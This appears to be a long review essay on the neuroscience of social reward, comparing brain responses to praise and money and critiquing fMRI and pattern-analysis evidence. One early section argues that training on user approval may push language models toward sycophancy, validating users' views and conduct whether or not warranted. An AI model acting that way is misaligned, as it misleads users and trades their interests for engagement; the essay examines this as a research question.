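# Social reward in the human brain, and how AI systems that give validation can exploit it

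## What a reward is, and the argument to be tested

A social reward is a reward that comes from how other people regard or treat us, such as being liked, praised, included or understood. People work for these rewards as they work for money, and brain-imaging studies have found that praise and money activate overlapping regions. Social reward now matters to the study of AI too, because conversational systems built on large language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it) can generate approving and sympathetic sentences at any hour and at almost no cost. Do people respond to approval from a machine as they do to approval from a person? If so, can a system that gives approval exploit that response?

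Some vocabulary has to come first. "Reward", "dopamine" and "validation" all have loose everyday uses, loose enough to settle the question by accident.

### Liking, wanting and learning

Researchers use the word "reward" for anything a person enjoys, works to obtain, or learns to repeat, which is broader than the everyday sense of a prize or payment. In *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, Báez-Mendoza and Schultz (2013) list similar elements but join them with "and", so that a reward prompts learning, draws approach and produces positive emotion. "Or" is safer because one of these elements can be present without the others.

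In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives. Wanting, in their technical sense, is the pull towards a reward, usually triggered by a cue such as the smell of a bakery or the buzz of a phone. It differs from a considered wish. Someone who has given up cigarettes may sincerely wish never to smoke again and still feel the pull when a stranger lights up. Learning covers the associations and predictions formed through experience, such as which cue comes before the reward and which action produces it.

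Habit can keep people eating food even when they like it less. In *The pull of the past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave film-goers popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. People liked the stale popcorn less, whether or not they usually ate popcorn at the cinema. Those who seldom did ate much less of it when it was stale, but those with a strong habit ate about 63% of the box either way. When the study was repeated in a meeting room with music videos, people with equally strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. This suggests that the cinema itself prompted the habitual eaters to eat, with little help from any pleasure in the food. The amount they ate was therefore a poor measure of their enjoyment, and anyone who measures satisfaction with an app by how often people return to it risks the same mistake.

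Wanting and liking can also occur separately, though much of the evidence for this comes from animals. Rats that taste sugar make rhythmic movements of the mouth and tongue, much as human infants do, and researchers read these as signs of pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, describe an early experiment on rats that had lost nearly all their brain dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers then thought produced pleasure. The rats no longer sought food, but they reacted to sugar on their tongues exactly as before. Later studies in people similarly found that suppressing dopamine did not reduce the pleasure volunteers reported from cocaine or amphetamine, even when it reduced their desire for more. Berridge and Robinson, who are parties to this dispute, wrote in 2016 that few neuroscientists who study reward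 still tied dopamine to pleasure. Popular writing about "dopamine hits" mostly still does.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a dissenting view. It describes the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that the brain specifies a goal once, and that this specification explains both the work an animal does to reach the goal and the emotion it has on getting there. Rolls argues that this is economical because genes that specify a goal have to produce both effects anyway. On this theory, the split between wanting and liking is only "apparent", and much of what is called wanting is approach behaviour that an animal has learned in response to a cue. How separate wanting and liking are in the brain is therefore an open question. To read the evidence on approval, it is enough to recognise that a rating of pleasure and a count of return visits are different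 measurements, and that neither can substitute for the other.

### The reward system

The idea that the brain has a circuit for reward goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner showed that rats would work for electrical stimulation at particular sites in the brain. *The Reward Circuit* (Haber and Knutson, 2009) draws on the half-century of anatomical research that followed to describe the circuit as a network that runs from the midbrain to the striatum and frontal cortex and back.

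The midbrain end consists of dopamine cells in two neighbouring areas, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Most of these cells respond to prediction error, which Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine reward prediction error coding*, defines as the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. The cells fire more when a reward is better than expected, fire less when it is worse, and don't change their firing when it is fully expected. The error drives learning because it measures how wrong the old expectation was. On this account, a compliment from a teacher who has never given one before should teach a pupil more than the tenth compliment of the day from an aunt who often praises them.

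Much of the dopamine goes to the striatum, which lies deep in each hemisphere. It is the input region of the basal ganglia, which neurologists long knew mainly for their part in movement. Its lower part, the ventral striatum, contains the nucleus accumbens and is the area most reward studies examine first. The ventral striatum also receives signals from frontal regions that deal with value. Recordings from single cells in monkeys have found some striatal cells that respond to a movement, some that respond to a reward, and many that respond to the combination. Some become active while the animal is still waiting for the reward. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz conclude that the striatum is a general-purpose region that brings reward and action together, and that it can take in social information among other kinds.

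The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds to pleasant tastes, sounds and sights, and also to money. Haber and Knutson suggest that part of it combines the different features of an option into a single value. For example, activity there falls when a buyer sees a high price and rises when a seller does, so it tracks what the price is worth to the person rather than the size of the number. The nearby dorsal anterior cingulate cortex seems to matter more when considerations conflict, as when someone loves a coat but thinks it is far too expensive.

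None of these regions is a pleasure centre. According to Berridge and Robinson, only small "hedonic hotspots" within larger structures can intensify liking. The hotspot in the rat's nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of its volume, and the rest can produce intense wanting but cannot increase liking. The reward system also has no clear boundary. Haber and Knutson report that neither the arrangement of cells nor their chemistry marks where the ventral striatum ends and the rest of the striatum begins. *Brain activations associated with anticipation and delivery of monetary reward* adds that dopamine fibres in humans reach the entire cerebral cortex, so tracing them does not show where the reward system ends. "Reward system" is a working label for regions that respond to many kinds of reward.

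### What a brain scan measures

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A volunteer does a task in a scanner that tracks oxygen in the blood. Active nerve cells receive more oxygen-rich blood, so a local change in the signal is an indirect sign that cells there have become more or less active. The signal lags a few seconds behind the cells' activity, and each point in the image averages over a very large number of cells. Haber and Knutson warn that fMRI cannot match the anatomical precision of tracing studies in animals.

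fMRI does not measure dopamine either, a caveat Berridge and Robinson raise about their own field's evidence. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants* describes work that combined fMRI with PET, a method that uses a radioactive tracer to estimate how much dopamine cells release. While volunteers did a task for money, fMRI activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum was correlated with dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens. The fMRI signal is therefore a reasonable hint about dopamine in tasks of this sort, but only a hint. The signal also does not measure pleasure. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge point out that when a region becomes active during a pleasant experience, the activity may cause the pleasure, follow from it, or merely accompany it.

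A brain scan reflects everything the brain is doing at the time, so researchers compare scans from two conditions and call the difference a contrast. For example, volunteers might read "people find you trustworthy" in some trials and "people find you of average height" in others. Subtracting the scans for the second sentence from the scans for the first removes what the two share, such as reading, lying still in a noisy scanner, and thinking about oneself. What remains includes the response to praise, but also the effects of any other differences between the sentences. The compliment may have been more surprising, or volunteers may have read it with more attention.

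Good study designs try to rule out these rival explanations. Haber and Knutson note that many studies of reward compare a reward with a punishment of similar size, since losing five dollars is about as arousing as winning five. Others separate the expectation of a reward from its arrival, because wanting belongs more to the first and liking to the second. A finding that "the ventral striatum responds to praise" means that it responded more to praise than to some other condition, and a reader needs to know what that condition was. Even then, the result doesn't establish which mental process the region was serving.

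### Approval, understanding and validation

Báez-Mendoza and Schultz treat social rewards as ordinary rewards that occur in a social setting, and they sort them by who acts and who receives. Their broad category includes the sight of others (male monkeys will give up some juice to look at a picture of a dominant monkey), gifts to charity, and the pleasure of watching someone else win. Social reward in the narrower sense, how others regard or treat us, covers cases where someone else acts and the person receives, such as praise, a friendly touch, or inclusion in a group. A good reputation also belongs here because it depends on what others think.

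Within this narrower class, people often confuse approval, understanding and validation. An example helps to distinguish them. Anna tells a friend about a quarrel with her brother, who forgot their mother's birthday. She called him selfish in front of his children, and he walked out.

The friend might reply, "You're the one who holds that family together." That is approval, which is a favourable judgement. Here the friend approves of Anna herself, without saying whether she was right to say what she did.

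Or he might say, "I don't think it was the birthday. You're tired of being the only one who remembers." If he is right, this is understanding, which means accurately grasping what she thinks and feels. He hasn't judged what she did, and he could still tell her that she had been cruel.

The friend might also say, "He had it coming. You were right to tell him." This is validation, which means telling a person that their feelings, views or conduct are justified, whether or not they are. The friend has heard only Anna's side of the story, so he is in a poor position to know whether she was right. "Anyone would have been hurt" validates her feeling, "he really is selfish" validates her view of her brother, and "you were right to tell him" validates her conduct. An honest friend could say the first and hold back the other two.

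Feeling understood is a person's sense that someone else grasps what they think and feel, and people can have that sense without being understood. If Anna's friend had only repeated her words back in a gentle voice, she might have felt thoroughly understood. If she ever found out that he hadn't understood her, it would be from something he said or did later. Any reward she gets from the exchange at that moment has to come through the feeling of being understood, because she has no other way to tell whether she is.

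### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI systems that give validation is at bottom an argument, and it runs as follows.

1. Approval and the feeling of being understood act as rewards.
2. They do so when the words come from a machine.
3. Training on users' approval selects for systems that supply them.
4. The supply can grow while the user's interests go unserved.

Therefore such systems can exploit the response.

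Each premise could be false even if the others are true, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. The statement that approval acts as a reward combines several claims. People might enjoy approval without seeking more of it, or seek more without enjoying it much, so evidence of one is only weak evidence of the other.

The claim about machines is less obvious. Perhaps a compliment is valuable because it comes from a person who could have kept quiet and whose opinion matters to others. Praise from a program might then mean no more than the verse in a greetings card. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz cite studies in which the striatum responded more strongly when people cooperated or shared winnings with another human than with a computer, which is some reason to doubt the claim. But those computers were partners in money games and did not talk, so the studies are limited evidence about a system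 that answers Anna in fluent and sympathetic prose.

The premise about training is about engineering and how people rate answers, so brain scans can't support or refute it. In preference training, developers adjust language models to produce more of the answers that people rate highly. If people rate answers higher when those answers take their side, this training will push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to affirm or agree with a user when this is not warranted. If people rate candid answers just as highly, or if developers correct for the bias, the premise fails however much people enjoy praise.

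Approval often serves the user's interests. Encouragement keeps people at difficult tasks, and someone in distress may need to hear that the distress makes sense. The argument depends on cases where approval keeps increasing after it has stopped helping, as when Anna hears for the fifth time that she was right and still hasn't called her brother. A defender of these systems could reply that users will gradually stop using them once the replies no longer help. The cinema-goers ate popcorn that was a week old, which is a reason not to rely on that.

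The four premises also do not establish the conclusion by themselves. A baker profits from a reward that customers enjoy and come back for, and that sometimes harms their health, but few people would say that he exploits them. Someone who accepts all four premises still has to say what a system that gives validation, or its developer, does that the baker does not.

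## Being liked and being paid: the evidence from brain scans

If approval is a reward, it should activate the brain regions that respond to other rewards. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing approval with money, which they can pay out in exact amounts and whose effects on the reward system they know well. Approval is harder to give in exact amounts. Some studies use written compliments from invented strangers, others use photographs of smiling faces, and one uses videos of a recent acquaintance exclaiming "Amazing!" The differences between these experiences may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

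### What strangers think of you

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned 19 people on two days. On one day the volunteers picked cards worth 0, 30 or 60 yen. On the other they read what they believed were strangers' impressions of them. The researchers had scripted these so they could choose how flattering each one was. As a control, the volunteers also read impressions of other people.

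The volunteers' striatum became active both when they learned that they had made a good impression and when they won money, and the active areas overlapped. NIPS's *Praise = money?* (2008), a press release from the Japanese institute where Sadato worked, shows one map laid over the other. Izuma and colleagues took the overlap as support for a "common neural currency", the hypothesis that the brain values different kinds of reward on one scale. The overlap fits that hypothesis but doesn't prove it, and in 2017 researchers reanalyzed the same scans to compare the patterns of activity within the shared area.

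The control matters because some words are pleasant whoever they describe. A volunteer who reads "honest" might be responding to a nice word, and not to the news that somebody thinks she is honest. Meshi, Morawetz and Heekeren (2013), in *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, used the same kind of control and explain how it works. The analysis takes the difference between strong and weak praise of the volunteer, then subtracts the difference between strong and weak praise of someone else:

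(strong praise of self − weak praise of self) − (strong praise of other − weak praise of other)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal is 6 when a volunteer reads that she is honest and 2 when she reads that she is direct, a difference of 4. When similar words describe a stranger, the signals are 4 and 1, a difference of 3. The pleasantness of the words can account for 3 of the 4 points. The remaining point depends on the praise being about her, though it could partly reflect closer attention.

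Meshi and colleagues filmed 31 people in Berlin answering questions for 10 to 15 minutes about their hobbies, their proudest achievement and so on. They told each person that ten strangers, who did not actually exist, would watch the video and choose words from a list of 200 to describe them. About three weeks later, the volunteers lay in the scanner and read the supposedly chosen words beneath their own photograph. In other trials, they read words about another participant, or picked one of three cards and won about 80 cents, about 30 cents or nothing.

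Afterwards the volunteers rated how desirable each word was, and the researchers used these ratings to sort strong praise from weak, because a word like "relaxed" may please one person and suggest laziness to another. Praise of the self and money again activated overlapping parts of the ventral striatum. The two responses were about the same size in the shared part of the nucleus accumbens. We can't infer from this how much money a compliment is worth, because the size of each response depends on which words and sums the researchers chose to compare.

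Meshi and colleagues also compared the brain responses with a Facebook questionnaire that the volunteers had filled in during recruitment. It covered their number of friends, their minutes per day on Facebook, and how much they agreed with statements such as "I would be sorry if Facebook shut down". The more strongly a volunteer's left nucleus accumbens responded to praise of themselves relative to praise of others, the higher they tended to score (r = 0.40). The response to money showed no such link.

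The result is suggestive but fragile. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16% of the variation in scores, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.62. Neither the right nucleus accumbens nor the simpler comparison of strong and weak praise of the self showed a significant correlation. The researchers picked the 31 volunteers from 84 candidates to cover a wide range of Facebook use, which tends to make a correlation larger than it would be in a random sample. The paper's title includes the word "predicts", but the volunteers completed the questionnaire before the scan. People who respond strongly to praise may be drawn to Facebook, or years of Facebook use may heighten the response, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

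### Learning from smiles and from dollars

The volunteers in these two studies read compliments but could do nothing to earn better ones. A reward should also teach people which actions to repeat. In her doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural and Behavioral Investigations of Social Reward Processing*, Lin (2012) tested whether approval does this in the same way as money. She analyzed data from 22 women after excluding five others, four of them because they had moved their heads too much.

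Each woman played two games with the same structure. On most trials she chose between two cartoon slot machines. On average, one machine's results were neutral and the other's were either good or bad. In the money game, she could win a dollar, lose a dollar or do neither. In the social game, she saw a photograph of a stranger's face and heard a word through headphones. A smiling face came with a word like "bravo", an angry face with one like "moron", and a neutral face with one like "stapler". She had to learn by trial and error which machines to choose.

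The women learned to repeat choices that produced either money or smiles, so the smiles met one test of a reward. By the tenth time a good machine came up, they chose it 92% of the time if it gave dollars and 72% of the time if it gave smiles. By the last third of the trials, the gap was no longer significant. Lin suggests that the women learned more slowly from smiles because a dollar may have been worth more to them than a smile in a photograph. *Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning* (Sailer, Wurm and Pfabigan, 2023) found no such disadvantage for social feedback in an online experiment, so the slower learning may also be peculiar to this task.

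Lin calculated three quantities for every trial and looked for brain regions where activity rose and fell with each one. The first was how much the woman valued the machines on offer, estimated from how often she had chosen each machine the last ten times it appeared. The second was the outcome, scored 1 if good, 0.5 if neutral and 0 if bad. The third was the prediction error, the outcome minus the value of the chosen machine. If a woman had chosen a machine eight of the last ten times, its value was 0.8. If she chose it again, a smile gave a prediction error of 0.2 and an angry face gave −0.8.

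In both games, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value of the machines and the outcome. Activity in the striatum tracked prediction errors for money, as many earlier studies had found, but for smiles no region passed the study's main statistical threshold. An area of striatum common to both games appeared only when Lin relaxed the threshold from p < 0.001 to p < 0.005 and accepted clusters as small as five voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, so more of them will pass a looser threshold by chance.

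The thesis includes this warning, but the abstract of the published article, Lin, Adolphs and Rangel (2011), *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates*, lists the common areas of striatum alongside the prefrontal ones without it. Someone who reads only the abstract will therefore overestimate the striatal evidence. The difference between the striatal and prefrontal evidence matters because prediction errors drive learning. This experiment gives good evidence that the brain registers a smile and a dollar in a common area, but only weak evidence that it learns from them through a common signal in the striatum.

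A woman who picks a machine and sees a happy face may be pleased because she takes the smile as a sign that she chose well, whatever she feels about the face itself. Lin therefore included trials in which both machines were identical, so neither choice was correct. Activity in the shared prefrontal area still tracked the outcome, about as strongly for faces as for money, so pleasure at choosing well does not explain the prefrontal result.

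Another design deals with the same problem by having people guess a right answer in both the money task and the social task. *An fMRI dataset of social and nonsocial reward processing in young adults* describes trials in which people guess which of two doors hides 50 cents, and others in which they guess which of two peers liked them based on their photo. Both tasks involve guessing correctly, so that can't explain a difference between the responses to money and to being liked. It could easily explain a similarity, though, so the design is better for finding what is special about approval than for showing what approval shares with money. A clear advantage over Lin's task is that the volunteers learn that somebody liked them, whereas the smiling strangers in Lin's photographs had no opinion of the women who saw them.

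### Waiting for money, waiting for a smile

The monetary incentive delay task is the standard tool for separating the expectation of a reward from its arrival. The volunteer sees a cue that money is at stake. A few seconds later a target appears, and the volunteer has to press a button before it disappears. The screen then shows whether the press was fast enough to win. In most versions, the program adjusts how long the target stays on screen so that fast and slow volunteers alike succeed on about two-thirds of trials.

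The social incentive delay task replaces the money with a smiling face, a thumbs-up or a kind message. Activity between the cue and the target reflects anticipation, and activity after the result reflects receipt. When the cue is an abstract shape, neither a face nor a coin is on the screen during anticipation, so the visual difference between them can't affect the comparison of social and monetary rewards.

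Three recent studies gave every participant both tasks, and each study got a different result. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (Blanchard, Shackman and colleagues, 2024) is a preprint on psychosis; *Your smile won't affect me* (Seitz, Ueltzhöffer and colleagues, 2023) is about childhood adversity; and *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (Vanova, Aldridge-Waddon and colleagues, 2025) is about differences in how much people enjoy social contact.

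| Study | People | Social reward | Money | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | 69, most with a psychotic disorder | Video of a familiar partner giving praise | Up to $1 a trial, with a video of falling coins | Both tasks activated the ventral striatum |
| Seitz and colleagues | 118, of whom 32 were healthy | Happy face | Picture of a wallet with coins | Anticipation activated the ventral striatum for faces only |
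| Vanova and colleagues | 20, all healthy | Avatar in company, for example receiving applause | Avatar holding a jar of coins | No significant difference in anticipation |

Blanchard and colleagues worked hardest to make the approval feel real. Before the scan, each participant did exercises with a partner that built some closeness between them. The praise in the scanner came from videos of that partner. After the best results, the partner grinned, gave a thumbs-up and exclaimed something like "Fantastic!" After lesser results, the partner smiled slightly and said the result was fine. On trials with no reward, the partner told the participant in a flat voice to get ready for the next trial.

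Both the praise and the money robustly activated the ventral striatum. But the main analysis covered each trial as a whole, from the cue to the result, so it doesn't show whether participants were looking forward to the praise or enjoying it. Participants with a weaker response to praise had more severe problems with motivation and pleasure, as rated by clinicians, but their response to money was not associated with these problems. Follow-up analyses traced the link with praise mostly to the moment when the praise arrived.

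The result from Seitz and colleagues looks like evidence that people anticipate approval more keenly than money. But it would be odd if the ventral striatum did not respond to the prospect of money, since that response is among the most familiar findings in this field.

 

The pictures are the more likely explanation. Participants saw a wallet of coins and rated the happy faces as more rewarding than the wallet. The activity for faces was also slight, in clusters of only two and three voxels. The average response to the social cue was 0.54 on the study's scale among people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.02 among healthy volunteers. Responses varied so much within each group that this difference was not reliable, but the healthy volunteers on their own showed almost no sign of anticipating the smile.

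In a study of 20 people, Vanova and colleagues found no significant difference between anticipating money and anticipating social reward. This is weak evidence that the brain treats the two alike, because a study this small can miss a real difference and the rewards were hypothetical. The volunteers succeeded on 54% of trials for money, 50% for social reward and 50% for a neutral outcome in which the avatar stood alone. These rates did not differ significantly, so the volunteers gave little sign of working harder for either reward than for nothing. The scans apparently showed no significant difference between the neutral cue and the other two either. Since the study didn't distinguish a reward from no reward, it could also have missed a difference between the two rewards.

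### Pooling the studies

Combining the results of many studies in a meta-analysis can help with samples this small. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Love is analogous to money in human brain*, compared the anticipation of social and monetary rewards across published studies. The social analysis covered 21 contrasts and 696 people, or about 33 people per contrast. They found that both kinds of anticipation involve common regions, which other research associates with positive value, how much something matters to a person, and preparing to act. The title's claim about love goes beyond the evidence, which concerns rewards such as a smile won by pressing a button quickly.

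Gu and colleagues took the brain coordinates where each study reported its strongest activity and tested where they cluster. This method can show where studies agree, but it doesn't estimate how large the response is. It can also miss regions that the original studies missed, because a region that fell just short of significance in ten small samples isn't counted at all.

In *Mapping social reward and punishment processing in the human brain*, Martins, Rademacher and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem by asking the original researchers for complete brain maps, which include responses too weak to reach significance. They excluded studies that had examined only a few preselected regions, because these would have biased the results towards the expected regions. They analysed receipt as well as anticipation, and found decreases in activity during anticipation that the individual studies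 had been too small to detect. Their analysis covered only the social task, so it supports a comparison with money only indirectly.

Separate meta-analyses of monetary reward, including *The Neural Substrate of Reward Anticipation in Health* (Wilson, Colizzi and colleagues, 2018), link the anticipation of money to the striatum, the amygdala, the insula and areas that prepare movement. Much of the same network also becomes active when people expect to lose money. The overlap between anticipating approval and anticipating money may therefore partly reflect readiness for something important, whether good or bad.

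The clearest differences between social and monetary rewards appear when the reward is received, though the sources disagree about which brain regions differ. *Motivation from Agency and Reward in Typical Development and Autism*, a review, associates social rewards mainly with the amygdala and monetary rewards with the thalamus. It also cites work in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and striatum tracked the size of both rewards. Vanova and colleagues, however, found activity in the left thalamus for both. The differences they found were largely in regions that process visual information, which is unsurprising because one video showed a jar of coins and another showed a group of people.

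A more plausible difference is that approval requires people to think about someone else's mind. The value of a compliment, unlike that of a coin, depends on what the giver meant. *The impact of sociality and affective valence on brain activation* (2023), a meta-analysis of pleasant and unpleasant experiences in general, found that social ones add activity in medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate areas, which researchers associate with working out what others think. Lin similarly says of her own results that a shared area for value does not mean the whole network is the same.

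### How much has replicated

The overlap in the striatum when people receive praise and money is the most secure of these findings. Researchers have found it in Japan, Germany and the United States, with written impressions, single words and videos, and in people with and without psychiatric diagnoses. For anticipation, the pooled data from 696 people deserve more weight than any of the three recent studies, and they point to shared regions. But many studies compare approval with money to answer a clinical question. In *Neural substrates for anticipation and consumption of social and monetary incentives*, for example, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared people who had mild symptoms of depression with healthy controls. Researchers choose the participants and rewards in such studies to suit the clinical question, so the studies are an uneven basis for conclusions about people in general.

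Claims about why one person responds to approval more than another need larger samples. There is no agreed minimum, but Seitz and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least 80 people for studies that correlate behaviour with brain activity during a task. The link with Facebook use is based on 31 people. The link between a weak response to praise and problems with motivation and pleasure is better supported, because Blanchard and colleagues found it in 69 people after another team had reported it in a psychosis sample of 71. The earlier team tested only social rewards, so the evidence that the link holds for approval but not for money comes only from Blanchard and colleagues' 69 participants.

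## Whether shared regions mean a shared mechanism

Praise and money activate overlapping parts of the striatum. In 2014, Christian Ruff and Ernst Fehr described two possible explanations for this overlap. In the extended common currency view, the same cells assign value to everything a person might want, including money and praise. In the social-valuation-specific view, the brain evolved separate cells for valuing social interactions, and these merely lie close to the cells that value money and food.

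Whether approval shares a mechanism with other rewards affects how much of the research on those rewards applies to it. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how cells in the striatum respond to juice, money and drugs. Much of that knowledge should carry over if the same cells respond to approval, but if different cells do, researchers would have to test each finding again with approval.

Overlap in a scan can't show which of the two views is right, because a single voxel contains a very large number of neurons. If half of them responded only to money and the other half only to praise, the voxel would be active for both and would look the same on the scan as one in which every neuron responded to both.

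### Comparing patterns within a region

Multivariate pattern analysis gives somewhat better evidence of whether two rewards share a mechanism. It measures how activity varies from voxel to voxel within a region, whereas an ordinary analysis measures how active the region is overall. Neurons of one kind are rarely spread evenly across voxels, so a reward that excites them should produce a recognisable pattern of stronger and weaker activity.

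In an invented example, winning money produces signals of 5, 1, 4 and 2 in a region's four voxels. If the same neurons respond to praise, praise should produce a similar pattern, perhaps 4, 2, 5 and 1, which correlates with the money pattern at r = 0.8. If different neurons respond to praise, the pattern might be 2, 4, 5 and 1, which has zero correlation with the money pattern. The average signal is 3 in all three patterns, so an ordinary analysis would find the same overlap in both cases.

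Wake and Izuma (2017), in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, applied this method to the scans that Izuma and colleagues had made of volunteers receiving money on one day and praise on another. They examined areas where both rewards had raised activity, in the caudate nucleus and the putamen on each side of the brain. They first correlated each volunteer's odd-numbered scanner runs with the even-numbered ones, and found that money and praise each produced a repeatable pattern. Then they correlated the money pattern with the praise pattern. In the left caudate nucleus, the average correlation was 0.069, small but significantly above zero (p = 0.019). They found no significant correlation in the left putamen (p = 0.43) or in either area on the right.

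They also trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell two conditions apart, to distinguish scans of people winning the most money from scans of people winning nothing. It used only the left caudate nucleus. On scans from the other day of the experiment, it correctly distinguished strong praise from no praise 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on praise distinguished the highest winnings from none 55.3% of the time.

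These figures are low, but neither classifier did much better on the reward it was trained on. The money classifier scored the same 59.9% on money, and the praise classifier scored 56.6% on praise. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to detect either reward in these scans.

### How much weight the patterns can bear

A correlation of 0.069 means one pattern accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other. Wake and Izuma infer that only a small subset of neurons responds to both rewards. They may be right, but noise also lowers correlations, so this figure can't tell us what share of neurons responds to both. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* offers a rough comparison. It compared the scans of people in pain with an established brain signature of pain, and even there the average correlation was only 0.074.

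The statistics are a bigger worry. Wake and Izuma used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Doubling it gives 0.038 for the correlation in the left caudate nucleus. When they repeated that test without a few outliers, the doubled p-value is 0.056, just above the usual cut-off for significance of 0.05.

Each classifier's result on the other reward remains clearly significant when its p-value is doubled, but the praise classifier's result on praise does not (its p-value rises to 0.056). The classifiers could also succeed just by detecting higher average activity across an area, because Wake and Izuma chose areas that both rewards had made more active. Removing the average level first would prevent this, but Wake and Izuma do not describe doing so. The correlation avoids this problem because it ignores the average level, but its statistical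 evidence is weaker than that from the classifiers when they were trained on one reward and tested on the other.

Wake and Izuma then searched the whole striatum, one small sphere at a time, and found similar patterns for money and praise only in the nucleus accumbens, on both sides. At each point they required three correlations to pass at p < 0.05, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0125% (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). That understates the risk, because two of the three correlations test only whether each reward produces a repeatable pattern, as expected in a region that responds to reward. Where both rewards do, the probability of a false match is nearer 5%, although the requirement that at least 50 adjoining voxels pass gives some protection.

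One result doesn't fit either view well. The pattern for strong praise of the volunteer resembled the pattern for faint praise of someone else in all four areas, but it did not resemble the pattern for money in all four. Wake and Izuma suggest that volunteers may have enjoyed seeing another person do badly, though they call this speculative. The patterns may also partly reflect something other than reward, such as attention.

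The 2017 analysis used the same 19 people as the 2008 study, so it isn't an independent replication. I think it makes a common code in the human striatum only somewhat more likely than the overlap alone did.

### A reversal in research on pain

Research on social pain shows how overlap can mislead. Many researchers believed that rejection draws on the brain's system for physical pain, largely because both activate the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the insula. Woo, Koban and colleagues tested this in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014) with 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. In some trials they looked at a photograph of their former partner or of a friend, and in others they felt painful heat or mild warmth on the forearm. They rated the painful heat and the photograph of their former partner as about equally unpleasant.

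A classifier trained to recognise pain distinguished painful heat from warmth with 92% accuracy in people whose data it had not been trained on. A classifier trained to recognise rejection distinguished former partners from friends with 80% accuracy. Each was only 59% accurate on the other's task, which did not differ reliably from chance. Within the cingulate and the insula, the patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated. Some of the researchers had earlier published scans of 40 of these people as evidence that pain and rejection share a representation. They now concluded the opposite and attributed the change to the finer analysis rather than to the 20 people added to the sample.

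Two different tests produced the 59% that counts as failure here and the 59.9% that counted as success for Wake and Izuma. Wake and Izuma averaged each person's accuracy over several scans and tested whether it was consistently above 50%. Woo and colleagues counted how many of 59 people the program classified correctly. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 72%, so they can't rule out a faint resemblance between pain and rejection. The case for separation rests on the drop in accuracy from 92% or 80% to 59%, and the classifiers for money and praise showed no such drop.

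Woo and colleagues also explain why pattern analysis is better at showing that two experiences differ in the brain than that they share a mechanism. Experiences that produce different patterns must involve different groups of neurons, but similar patterns may also come from different neurons, because a scan blurs together the many neurons that share a blood supply. The analysis of praise and money could therefore have provided strong evidence against a common code. It did not, but no result from it could have proved that a common code exists.

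Woo and colleagues found a few regions, including the striatum, where a classifier trained on pain also worked on rejection, and vice versa. Neither painful heat nor the sight of a former partner is a reward, so similar patterns in the striatum may reflect something broader than value, such as preparing to act on whatever matters at the moment. The same could be true of the overlap in striatal responses to praise and money.

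### What single neurons do

Recordings from single neurons avoid the blurring, but the ones on this question come from animals. Báez-Mendoza and Schultz describe experiments in which monkeys chose between juice alone and a different amount of juice with a picture of another monkey. If a monkey chooses 0.8 ml with a picture of a high-ranking male over 1 ml alone, it gives up 0.2 ml of juice to see the picture. Researchers varied the amounts until the monkey chose each option equally often, which let them calculate how much juice the picture was worth to it.

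The monkeys' choices thus reflected a common scale for juice and pictures, but the large majority of reward-responsive neurons in the front part of the striatum responded to only one type of reward. Wake and Izuma report that 6% encoded both. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, tracked either the amount of juice or the value of the picture. When the monkey chose to look, activity in a parietal area tracked both. These findings suggest that the brain can compare rewards without using the same neurons to register each one.

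The 6% figure for juice and pictures is poor evidence that social rewards have a separate system, because striatal neurons evidently also distinguish between rewards that aren't social. Wake and Izuma cite recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens in which 8% of neurons responded to both juice and cocaine, and 15% to both juice and alcohol. In a similar study of monkeys, no neurons responded to both juice and a drug.

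Studies of whole brain regions in humans allow for a mixture of shared and separate mechanisms. *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, a meta-analysis, found that social and non-social learning use the same areas, except perhaps for some social error signals in the left striatum. It compares this to an hourglass, with specialised regions for perceiving and acting on either side of a narrow shared stage that processes value. *A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* also found a shared reward network, but social choices activated areas further back in the medial prefrontal cortex than non-social choices did.

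Researchers still disagree about whether the brain values everything on a single scale. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* calls the evidence for a common scale broad and convergent, while *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether one exists.

### Reverse inference and the "dopamine hit"

Even if praise and money produced identical brain activity, we still wouldn't know what people felt. Inferring a mental process from brain activity, such as pleasure from activity in the striatum, is called reverse inference. *When fixing problems kills personal development* credits the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack with an influential argument that many such inferences are invalid. It gives the example of the anterior cingulate cortex, where researchers took activity as a sign of mental conflict until others showed that effort alone also activates it.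 *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* adds that the same area responds to gaining and losing rewards.
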